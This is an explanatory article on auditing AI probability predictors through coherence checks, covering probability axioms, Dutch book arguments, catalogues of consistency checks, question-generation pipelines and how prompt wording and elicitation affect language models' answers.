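# Auditing AI predictors by checking whether their probabilities are coherent

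## Coherent probabilities and the case for testing them

A coherence audit tests an AI system that answers questions with probabilities. The auditor asks the system a planned series of related questions and checks whether a single probability distribution could have produced all the answers. The auditor can do this before the outcomes are known. For example, if the system gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 40% chance that it will stay dry, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

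A predictor is an AI system that returns a probability for a question, possibly given a stated condition. A language model acts as a predictor when someone asks it for the probability that a candidate will win an election. Other predictors run inside software. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes models that take a text and a question about it and return a probability instead of prose; a company's code then sends a customer's message to the billing department if the probability that it asks for a refund exceeds a threshold. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, define a forecaster as a function from questions to numbers between 0 and 1, which does not require its answers to different questions to be related.

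### Answers that nobody can mark

The obvious way to test a predictor is to compare its answers with what happened. For forecasts, this means waiting, sometimes for years. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked a language model about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. An auditor can use past events instead, but a language model's training data may include their outcomes, and a new kind of question may have no suitable past cases.

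Some outcomes can never be observed. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a jailed suspect, since no court will ever learn whether he would have reoffended if released. Their other main example is chess, where engines play better than any human. Anyone can see who won a game, but no human can reliably check an engine's estimate of a single position.

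In all these cases, an auditor can still check whether a model's forecasts respect the logical relations between questions. Fluri and colleagues gave an example three years before the 2026 World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team must survive that stage to win. If the model gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

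A predictor that performs well can still have such faults. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 chess positions without pawns, which changes nothing about the game, and compared the engine Leela Chess Zero's evaluations before and after. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the evaluation moved by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions. These cases are rare, but each is an error that no human could have found by judging the engine's evaluations one at a time.

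### The axioms and the atoms

For finitely many events, probabilities obey three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists in this form:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is true as a matter of logic.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both occur.

Conditional probability comes in by definition: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

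Exactly one of A and not A must occur, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If A can occur only when B does, then P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B occurs without A. That probability is at least zero, so P(A) ≤ P(B), which is the World Cup rule. A consistency check tests one such relation.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution yields every number in the set. The auditor does not need to know which distribution does so, or whether it matches the world.

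For example, the two events "rain in Boston tomorrow" and "rain in New York tomorrow" have four possible joint outcomes, called atoms: rain in both cities, only in Boston, only in New York, or in neither. A distribution gives each atom a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the atoms that belong to it. In the table, a 1 means that the atom belongs to the event.

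| Atom | Weight | Rain in Boston | Rain in New York | Rain in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain in Boston only | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain in New York only | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain in neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of the event** | | **0.5** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

A predictor that answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore coherent on these three questions. If the auditor also asks for the chance of rain in Boston given rain in New York, the only coherent answer is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the predictor had answered 0.95 instead of 0.6, each of the three answers would still look reasonable alone, but no weights could produce all of them, because the probability of rain in at least one city cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

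Logical relations between events reduce the number of atoms. The two World Cup events have three atoms rather than four, since "wins the cup but goes out in the group stage" is impossible. Each unrelated yes-or-no event the auditor adds doubles the number of atoms, so large question sets quickly become unwieldy. Andrews and Sarkar sort a stock's daily return into four ranges, so one day has 4 atoms, from which they form 14 events worth asking about. Four days in a row have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 atoms.

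If the second axiom covers every logical truth, a predictor must give probability 1 even to theorems that are very hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that someone with no idea whether such a statement holds may have better grounds for saying 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by constructing events whose logical relations are obvious, such as "falls in this range" and "does not fall in this range", so a predictor's failure on them can't be excused by the difficulty of the logic.

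### A bet that cannot lose

If a predictor assigns P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.4, its probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 1.1 instead of 1. We can also see the fault by treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A bettor who sells the predictor half a ticket on each event receives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. Exactly one of the two events will occur, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and gains 0.05 whatever happens.

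A set of bets that is made at the predictor's stated probabilities and guarantees it a loss is called a Dutch book. Each bet looks fair by itself, since by the predictor's own estimate a ticket on A is worth exactly the 0.7 it costs. The loss comes from holding both. If the answers had been 0.5 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought the half tickets instead, paying 0.45 and collecting 0.50.

Andrews and Sarkar show a Dutch book against real answers from a language model. The model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's recent standard deviation), 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges should add up to the probability for the wide one, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains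 about 0.011 whatever the return turns out to be.

*La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) gave the general result its classic form. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) restates it for the probabilities that an AI system reports: they are coherent if and only if no Dutch book can be made against them.

One half of the theorem has a short proof. If the stated probabilities are coherent, some distribution yields them. Under that distribution, every bet at a stated price has an average gain of zero, and so does every combination of such bets. A combination that gained on every atom would have an average gain above zero, so no such combination exists.

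The other half is easiest to see as geometry. The answers to A and not A form a point, here (0.7, 0.4). The correct pair is (1, 0) if A occurs and (0, 1) if it does not. A distribution is a weighted average of these two cases, so the coherent answers fill the straight line between them, and (0.7, 0.4) lies off that line. With more events, the coherent region becomes a solid with flat faces and no dents, and a flat surface can separate it from any point outside. The direction at right angles to that surface gives the stakes. In the example, this direction weights both events equally, so the bettor sells the same amount of each.

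The "if and only if" matters in practice because incoherent probabilities can pass a short list of checks. Suppose a predictor gives 0.4 to each of three labels, exactly one of which must be right, and 0.6 to the negation of each. Every negation check passes, yet the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1.2. Kato reports a case of this kind from an audit of a commercial model by Li and colleagues, in which three mutually exclusive labels, asked about one at a time, received probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, can search over all possible bets and find any incoherence. As Andrews puts it, no further test of the same data can reject a model that passes.

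Nobody has to place any of these bets. A chapter of course notes, *Probabilism*, compares measuring belief with bets to weighing an object against copies of the standard kilogram. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat the "profit" in their results as a measure of incoherence, since nobody can trade against the model's answers.

The audit relies only on the arithmetical fact that a Dutch book is possible exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Philosophers dispute whether a Dutch book also shows that an incoherent person is irrational, but the audit does not depend on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry sets out several doubts: the person can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and could even profit, because the same bets in the opposite direction guarantee a gain. These are good objections to a claim about what people ought to believe.

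### What coherence is not

Accuracy is how close the stated probabilities are to what happened. A predictor that gives 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to no rain on a day that stays dry is coherent but almost as inaccurate as possible. Andrews and Sarkar describe a more extreme case, a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Coherence and accuracy tended to go together across the language models that they and Paleka and colleagues tested, but the definition of coherence doesn't guarantee this.

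A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. A predictor that gives 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain every day, in a place where it rains on 40 days in 100, is coherent but badly calibrated. A predictor can also be calibrated but incoherent, as in an example from Kato. An event A occurs in half of all cases. The predictor gives A a probability of 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, and always gives not A a probability of 0.5. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, since not A happens half the time, but they add up to 1.5 when A occurs and 0.5 when it does not, instead of 1.

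Repeatability, giving the same answer twice, is also different from coherence. A predictor that gives 0.7 for A and 0.4 for not A in all ten of ten sessions is repeatable but incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar put each question five times to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. A bettor could still have locked in a profit of at least 0.1% of the total stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days they examined. A sensible audit allows for small variation between runs. Paleka and colleagues, for example, would not discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another.

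A coherent set of answers also does not show what the system believes. Andrews and Sarkar call coherence a property of responses, which may or may not match any belief behind them.

### The steps of an audit

Andrews reduces the procedure to generating the events, collecting the answers and computing the penalty, but an audit meant to support a decision about a predictor involves more than these three steps.

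1. **Choose the questions and state the relations between them.** Paleka and colleagues paired each base question with its negation, for instance, and used a language model to reject pairs in which the second question did not truly negate the first. Errors at this stage are costly, because a wrongly stated relation can make a sound predictor fail.
2. **Put the questions to the predictor.** The procedure for obtaining a probability, called elicitation, covers the prompt, the session, the way of reading out the number and the count of repetitions.
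3. **Measure how far the answers are from coherent,** and compare the result with a tolerance fixed in advance.
4. **Divide the work when there are too many answers to check together,** and keep track of which relations the divided test leaves out.
5. **Interpret the result.** The auditor works out what a pass or a failure implies about accuracy and calibration on these questions.
6. **Decide what to do with it.** The developer may correct or retrain the predictor, examine its internal mechanism as well as its outputs, or cite the audit as evidence in an argument that the system is safe to use.

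## Choosing the questions and the relations between them

A consistency check pairs a relation between questions, such as negation, with a relation that the answers must satisfy, such as adding up to 1. Fluri and colleagues gave this idea a general form for models whose answers nobody can mark. For a model f and questions x₁ to xₙ, a check has the form:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) implies S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

R is a relation between the questions, and a person can verify that it holds. When it does, the correct answers must satisfy a second relation, S, whatever those answers are. Software engineers have long used the same approach, which they call metamorphic testing. When nobody knows the right output of a program, they run it on related inputs and compare the results.

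### A catalogue of checks

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks for yes-or-no forecasts. The table lists these and four more: partition, Bayes' rule and two kinds of monotonicity. As in the earlier example, A is rain in Boston tomorrow, B is rain in New York tomorrow, and the predictor has answered P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.4.

| Check | What coherent answers satisfy | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
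| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Implication | P(heavy rain in Boston) ≤ P(A) | 0.55 and 0.5 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | P(A and B) = 0.45, above 0.4 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | P(A or B) = 0.45, below 0.5 |
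| Conjunction with disjunction | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, but 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| Split disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.6, but 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Partition | Exclusive cases that cover everything add up to 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but 0.3 |
| Chain rule (C is rain in Philadelphia) | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, but 0.25 |
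| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.5, but 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, but 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Monotonicity over time | P(rain by Friday) ≤ P(rain by Sunday) | 0.7 and 0.65 |
| Monotonicity over dose | P(pass given 10 hours of study) ≤ P(pass given 20 hours) | 0.6 and 0.5 |

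Equality checks are stricter than inequality checks. The conjunction check is an inequality, so if the predictor gives 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, any answer for "A and B" from 0 to 0.4 passes. An equality allows only one value for the last answer once the predictor has given the others. In the row that combines conjunction and disjunction, the four answers (0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7) pass the conjunction check and the disjunction check separately but are still incoherent.

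Every row except the last follows from the meaning of the words and the axioms. The last row also requires the premise that more study never lowers the chance of passing.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tried the framework in three areas where humans can't easily mark the answers. In chess, the rules supply the relations. Besides rotating boards without pawns, they took 400,000 positions from master-level games and applied three further checks to the engine Leela Chess Zero:

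- Swapping the two players' positions should leave the evaluation unchanged.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation either.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little, since the engine already assumes best play.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.01% of the swapped positions, 0.05% of the forced moves and 0.2% of the recommended moves. In one master-level position, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. The move allowed White a mating attack, so in this case the inconsistency revealed a mistake that would have lost the game.

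The forecasting experiment tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of 2023, on 380 questions in 1,220 variants. The negation and paraphrase questions came from Autocast, an existing set of forecasting questions, and the rest were created by hand and with GPT-4's help. Each violation received a score from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.2 counted as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs, 12.5% of paraphrase sets, 16.0% of the questions about quantities that can only move one way, and 58.8% of the sets testing Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four, with 52.6% on negation.

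The high figure for Bayes' rule is partly due to the scoring. The score for that check is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as strong, whereas the probabilities in a negation pair have to sum to a value more than 0.2 away from 1. The four rates therefore can't be used to rank the checks by difficulty, but they can be used to compare the two models on each check.

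The bail experiment used criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers made ten altered records, each clearly better or worse than the original, by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the arrest between a misdemeanour and a felony. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers attribute the low rate to each record containing few facts, which makes it easy for a model to apply a simple rule.

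### Relations from logic and relations from facts

The chess symmetries follow from the rules of the game. The bail relation rests on the norm that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect. Most people would accept this norm, but it doesn't follow from the axioms of probability, and the answers in the bail test were decisions rather than probabilities. Some of the relations between the forecasting questions come from logic, and others come from facts.

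Two of the quantities that Fluri and colleagues asked about for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 were the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest and the men's 100-metre world record. The number of climbers cannot fall, by definition. The world record should only get faster, but officials can annul a record after a doping case, as they did with Ben Johnson's, and the official time then gets slower. A model that forecasts a slightly slower record in 2032 than in 2028 is therefore almost certainly wrong, but an auditor can't prove it from the axioms of probability.

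These questions also asked for a quantity instead of a probability. If a total can't fall over time, neither can the mean or median of a coherent forecast of it, but the single most likely value can. The auditor should therefore specify which of the three the predictor should report, or avoid the problem by asking for probabilities. For example, the chance that more than 10,000 people will have climbed Everest by 2032 must be at least the chance that they will have done so by 2028.

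When a check relies on a factual assumption, a predictor may fail it because the auditor's assumption is wrong. In the instructions for their implication check, Paleka and colleagues reject a pair of questions that relies on such an assumption. The first question is whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is whether Asia will then have at least 3 billion residents. A yes to the first guarantees a yes to the second only if the world still has at least 6 billion people, which seems likely because it has 8 billion today.

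An auditor who wants to keep such a pair can also ask about the missing fact. If A and the fact W together imply B, then P(B) must be at least P(A) + P(W) − 1. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that at least half the world's people live in Asia, and 0.95 that the world population is at least 6 billion. Its probability that at least 3 billion people live in Asia must then be at least 0.85. An answer of 0.87 fails the careless check, which requires at least 0.9, but passes the correct one. An answer of 0.7 fails both, which shows that the predictor's probabilities are incoherent.

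Even people looking for the line can easily miss it. The same instructions treat "a computer can receive emails" as implying "a computer is connected to the internet". The implication usually holds, but an office can run email on a closed network.

Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that always hold, so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer violations. That is the right choice for an audit whose result may count against a predictor. The auditor can also run world-dependent checks, as long as they report these separately and have a person read each failure.

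### How wording breaks a relation

A relation that holds in principle can fail because of how the questions are worded. The most common problem is ambiguous resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer turned out to be yes. Paleka and colleagues quote a question from the forecasting site Metaculus that asks in its title whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Its criteria count any landing up to 31 December 2030, so a landing in June 2030 would be a "yes" under the criteria despite missing the title's deadline. If a predictor follows the title when answering the question and the criteria when answering its negation, its two probabilities may not add up to 1.

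One of the machine-generated questions has a worse fault, because its criteria contradict each other. It asks whether India will report a successful winter harvest. The criteria first count as successful any yield that meets the five-year average, then require production at least 5% above that average. A harvest 2% above average would meet the first criterion but not the second. The next step of the process copied these criteria into a question about Pakistan, so one error can spread to many related questions.

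Paraphrases carry the same risk. Fluri and colleagues paired a question about whether the Cavendish banana's export share will fall below 50% "by 2035" with a version that says "before 2035". Some readers include the year 2035 in the first but not in the second. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand and still warn that some may describe different events. Negations can also be inexact. "Will parliament reject the bill?" is not the exact negation of "will the bill pass?", because the government could withdraw the bill.

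Conditional questions are the hardest to word because "if" has several meanings. Suppose that a barometer falls on 30% of days, a storm comes on 30% of days, and both happen on 24%. The conditional probability of a storm given that the barometer falls is 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8. But someone can also read "if the barometer falls" causally, as "if we push the needle down". Pushing the needle doesn't change the weather, so the answer on that reading is 0.3. The check then multiplies this answer by the 0.3 chance that the barometer falls, compares the result, 0.09, with the 0.24 chance of both events, and records a large violation, even though 0.3 is correct on the causal reading. The wording "Suppose you learn that the barometer has fallen" is less likely to be read causally.

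"If A then B" can also mean that A doesn't happen, or B does, or both. With P(A) = 0.1 and P(B given A) = 0.2, that statement has a probability of 0.92. Paleka and colleagues resolve a conditional question to neither yes nor no if the condition fails, like a cancelled bet. An auditor should write this rule into the question.

Adding a condition to a question can also change what its other words refer to. "Will the president sign the treaty in 2029?" is about whoever holds the office. If "given that the challenger wins the 2028 election" is added, a reader may take "the president" to mean the incumbent in the original question and the challenger in the conditional one. Using names and dates in both questions prevents this.

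Some relations fail because the forecast itself changes the outcome. A public forecast that a bank will collapse can start a run on it. Two forecasts made separately could then contradict each other even though each would be correct if it were published. Fluri and colleagues say their framework does not currently cover such cases.

### Generating question sets and verifying them

Writing thousands of linked questions by hand is slow, so Paleka and colleagues built a four-stage pipeline around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

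1. They collected base questions from two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, from news articles, and from GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o then rejected questions that were vague or whose title and details disagreed. Of more than 500 questions from the two sites, 242 survived.
2. They paired questions for the checks that need more than one. To avoid oddities such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a language model scored 2,000 candidate combinations from 0 to 10 for relevance, and they kept the top 200 for each check.
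3. GPT-4o wrote the negation, conjunction or other compound question. The instructions ask for forms such as "Will either of the following occur: (a) … (b) …?", because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose one.
4. A further call to the model rejected sets that lacked the intended relation. For implication, it also had to reject pairs that mean the same thing and pairs in which the second question is only vaguer. An epidemic of "over 15 per 100,000 people" implies one of "over 10 per 100,000", but the instructions do not accept "a large number of people" as the second definition.

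The researchers reviewed generated questions themselves to refine the prompts, but their paper still includes the Mars question as an example of the stored format, although its title and criteria give dates a year apart. A model that writes a flawed question may also miss the flaw when checking it, and GPT-4o was also one of the forecasters being tested. An auditor should at least use a different model for verification and have people read a random sample of the finished sets. Reading only the sets a predictor failed would miss faulty relations that let it pass when it shouldn't have.

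The relevance filter can also worsen the wording problem. Its model example of a worthwhile pair is an election result and economic growth, chosen because the first might affect the second. Such pairs make the causal reading of "if" more likely. Fluri and colleagues reduced this risk in their Bayes' rule questions by choosing events that were neither independent nor causally linked in any obvious way.

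To make compound questions, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o merge two questions and their criteria into one natural-sounding question. Printing both originals with their criteria and adding "answer yes if both resolve yes" would have preserved every detail, but the unfamiliar format might have made forecasters behave differently. They concede that only the newest models could do the merging. An auditor could ask a sample of questions in both forms to see whether the failure rate depends on the form.

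### Relations that hold by construction

In some domains the auditor needs no verifier. If the outcome is a number, the auditor can divide its range into bins and ask whether the outcome falls in a given combination of them. Four bins have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Leaving out the empty one and the one that covers the whole range gives the 14 events that Andrews and Sarkar used for stock returns. A short program can write the questions and list every relation among them, so the relations don't depend on a language model's interpretation of their wording.

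Auditors can use thresholds and deadlines to apply the method to other subjects. "Australia's economy grows by at least 4% in 2027" implies that it grows by at least 3%, which implies that it grows by at least 2%. "A referendum takes place by 2028" implies that one takes place by 2030. The auditor still has to specify which bin includes each boundary value and which release of the official figures counts, since statistical offices revise them.

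Constructing questions with known relations makes the audit more certain but narrows the topics it can cover. A predictor that is coherent about bins of stock returns may still be incoherent about court cases or wars, where the relations depend on the meaning of long sentences. A sensible question set has a core of constructed families, in which any failure is the predictor's error, and a broader group of generated questions, a sample of which people have checked.

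### Checks that still discriminate

Checks also become less informative as models improve. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models on 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure. Its score is a signed version of the negation check, calculated by adding the two answers, in percent, and subtracting 100. All 16 models' scores differed significantly from zero, ranging from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, to −7.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario stated the true rate, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

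Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism. Such a score is evidence of incoherence but not of optimism, because the sum of the success and failure probabilities rises just as much when a model overstates failure. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic at +6.1, yet its average answers were about 50% for success and 56% for failure.

They also ran a conjunction check and a dose-response check on five models. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini Flash 3 made no conjunction errors, while Haiku 4.5 made errors in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. In the dose-response check, the evidence for an outcome grows stronger or weaker in four steps, and the probability should move with it. The five models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. When three of the models were given both checks in ten languages, their probabilities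 moved the wrong way in 26% to 47% of dose-response comparisons.

Cho and Koshiyama treat both tests as probability axioms and conclude that post-training repairs one-step coherence more easily than it repairs multi-step reasoning. But the axioms don't require the dose-response relation. Suppose the four steps are 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours of study. These conditions exclude one another, so the axioms allow any four numbers between 0 and 1 as the chances of passing. A predictor could reasonably assign a lower chance at 20 hours, because a student who needs that much study may be struggling.

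Adding a fact to the earlier ones at each step doesn't help either. A predictor may give an outcome a probability of 0.6 given the first fact and 0.4 given both, even if the auditor meant the second fact to make the outcome more likely. These answers are coherent if, for example, the second fact has a 20% chance given the first, and the outcome has a 65% chance when only the first fact holds, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.6.

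The reversals may still reveal a weakness in the models. If a scenario says that a patient has taken more of an effective drug, and the predicted chance of recovery falls, the model has probably made an error. But a reversal rate of about 30% doesn't show that these models break the rules of probability 30% of the time, because it can also include items whose correct direction is debatable and small fluctuations between neighbouring steps.

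The near-zero conjunction rates also need caution because they seem to rest on few comparisons. The breakdown by language uses ten sets of conjunction questions, and its rates vary in steps of five percentage points, as they would if each rate came from about twenty comparisons. A model that erred one time in ten would have about a 12% chance of making no errors in twenty independent comparisons.

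An auditor can keep the dose-response idea without the assumption about the world by using a comparison that Paleka and colleagues suggest for future work. The auditor asks the predictor for the two probabilities and, separately, which case is more likely. If the predictor ranks the student with 20 hours as more likely to pass but gives that student the lower probability, its answers contradict each other, regardless of how studying affects passing.

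A second way to keep checks informative is to prefer equalities to inequalities. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the conjunction bounds in 24% of the sets that Paleka and colleagues built from questions on forecasting sites, and the equality relating conjunction and disjunction in 65%.

It also helps to try the question set on a predictor that answers 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a predictor passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks. By the same arithmetic, it also passes implication, conjunction, disjunction and the equality linking conjunction and disjunction, which makes seven of the ten checks. It fails the split disjunction, because 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5, and the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. It also fails a partition into three cases. If a constant answer can pass a question set, the set needs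 more checks of the kinds this predictor fails.

The set also needs variety because an audit that tests only one relation can show a clear improvement while failures on other relations increase. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes' rule failures from 58.8% to 68.6%.

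When random questions reveal few failures, the auditor can search for questions that reveal more. In chess, Fluri and colleagues generated new positions from those with the largest inconsistencies, and found evaluation changes above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% under random sampling. They also tested a legal language model on human-rights cases by paraphrasing one fact per case. Rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts, while rewording a random fact rarely changed the verdict. Such searches show how badly a predictor can fail, but their failure rates don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use, so the auditor should keep the questions found by searching separate from the random ones.

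## Putting the questions to the predictor

A model can pass or fail an audit on the same events, depending on how the auditor asks about them. Andrews and Sarkar showed this in an experiment on stock returns, using 365,100 answers from 15 language models.

### The stock-return experiment

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and picked two stocks on each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns with their dates, but not the company's name. The four bins had edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and each prompt asked for the probability, to four decimal places, of one of the 14 events built from them. In the baseline version, they asked each question in a new session so that no answer could influence another.

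They ran the baseline five times on GPT-OSS-120B. On average, a bettor could have guaranteed a profit of 0.0021 per unit staked (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). A predictor whose probabilities for A and not A add up to 1.004 would offer about the same profit. Rounding to four decimals could explain at most 0.00005 of the bettor's profit. The profit was at least 0.005 on 15 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6 of those.

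The other 14 models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered the baseline questions once each. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest profit, 0.199, which is equivalent to probabilities for A and not A that add up to about 1.4 or 0.6.

Andrews and Sarkar also computed each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a predictor that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The worst score was only 10% above the best, while the highest profit was about 100 times the lowest. Profit and Brier score ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.91). Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score, so 100 stock-days were enough to rank most of the models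 by coherence but not by accuracy.

Profits rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. For each date, the researchers showed GPT-OSS-120B both stocks' returns and asked the 14 questions about each stock, plus 16 about joint outcomes, such as stock A in the lowest bin and stock B in the highest. Adding these 16 questions raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely anyway, because extra questions can raise the largest guaranteed profit but can't lower it.

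They therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about single bins and four about joint outcomes. In the "linked" sets, the joint questions divided up one bin, for example by combining A's lowest bin with each of B's four bins. Those four probabilities have to add up to the probability of A's lowest bin. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint questions concerned four different bins of A, so the only requirement was that each probability not exceed that of its bin. The linked sets gave a higher profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days. Because equalities are stricter checks, errors of the same size would produce more profit in the linked sets, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles linked questions worse.

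Coherence was also worse for distant dates. For questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the baseline.

### Separate sessions or one joint query

Andrews and Sarkar made separate sessions the baseline because they represent a service that answers single questions from many users. A joint query represents an analyst who submits a list of questions and reads the answers together.

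When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one query, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding alone would produce. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced the profit. But pairing events that merely overlapped or excluded each other increased it, so answering several questions at once isn't enough to make the model more coherent. Including the complement probably helps because the model can easily work out the second answer from the first. After writing 0.3 for an event, it only has to write 0.7 for the complement.

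A model that gives coherent answers to related questions in a joint query may still give incoherent answers when separate users ask those questions one at a time. An auditor of a single-question service should therefore not rely on a pass on a joint query.

Joint queries may also make a model's answers less faithful to the evidence it was given. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere, either one at a time or all in one reply. The values from a single reply were more consistent with each other but matched the given points less closely. In a single reply, each value depends on the values before it, so an early mistake can spread. They tested curves rather than event probabilities, but the result is a reason to check accuracy as well as coherence when an audit uses joint queries.

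The benefit of asking jointly also depends on the system. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the audit that Kato cites, Li, He and Li tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. They asked Jev ten related questions about each item, once in separate requests and once in a single request. In both cases, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Jev may process the questions separately even when they arrive together, but this is unknown because its design is not public.

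### What else the prompt contains

Andrews and Sarkar also changed the text around the question. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the number of the 60 returns that fell in each bin reduced the profit. Instructing it to count the returns itself, start from the resulting shares and then apply its judgment increased the profit sharply. Naming the company increased the profit slightly, and adding a news headline increased it much more. A headline may well improve a forecast, but the model has to interpret it anew in each session and may weight it differently from one answer to the next.

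In another version, the prompt included a short note from the requester. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence. The largest increases, about tenfold, came from a note saying that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and from one expressing optimism. Even remarks that the requester had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70% had statistically significant effects.

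Some of these notes might carry information, since an optimistic investor may know something about the company. But the same note accompanied all 14 questions, so a sensible reaction would have changed the answers coherently. The failures may have happened because a mention of 70% draws every answer towards 70%. Suppose the model would otherwise give 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not A, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7. The answers become 0.61 and 0.43, which add up to 1.04.

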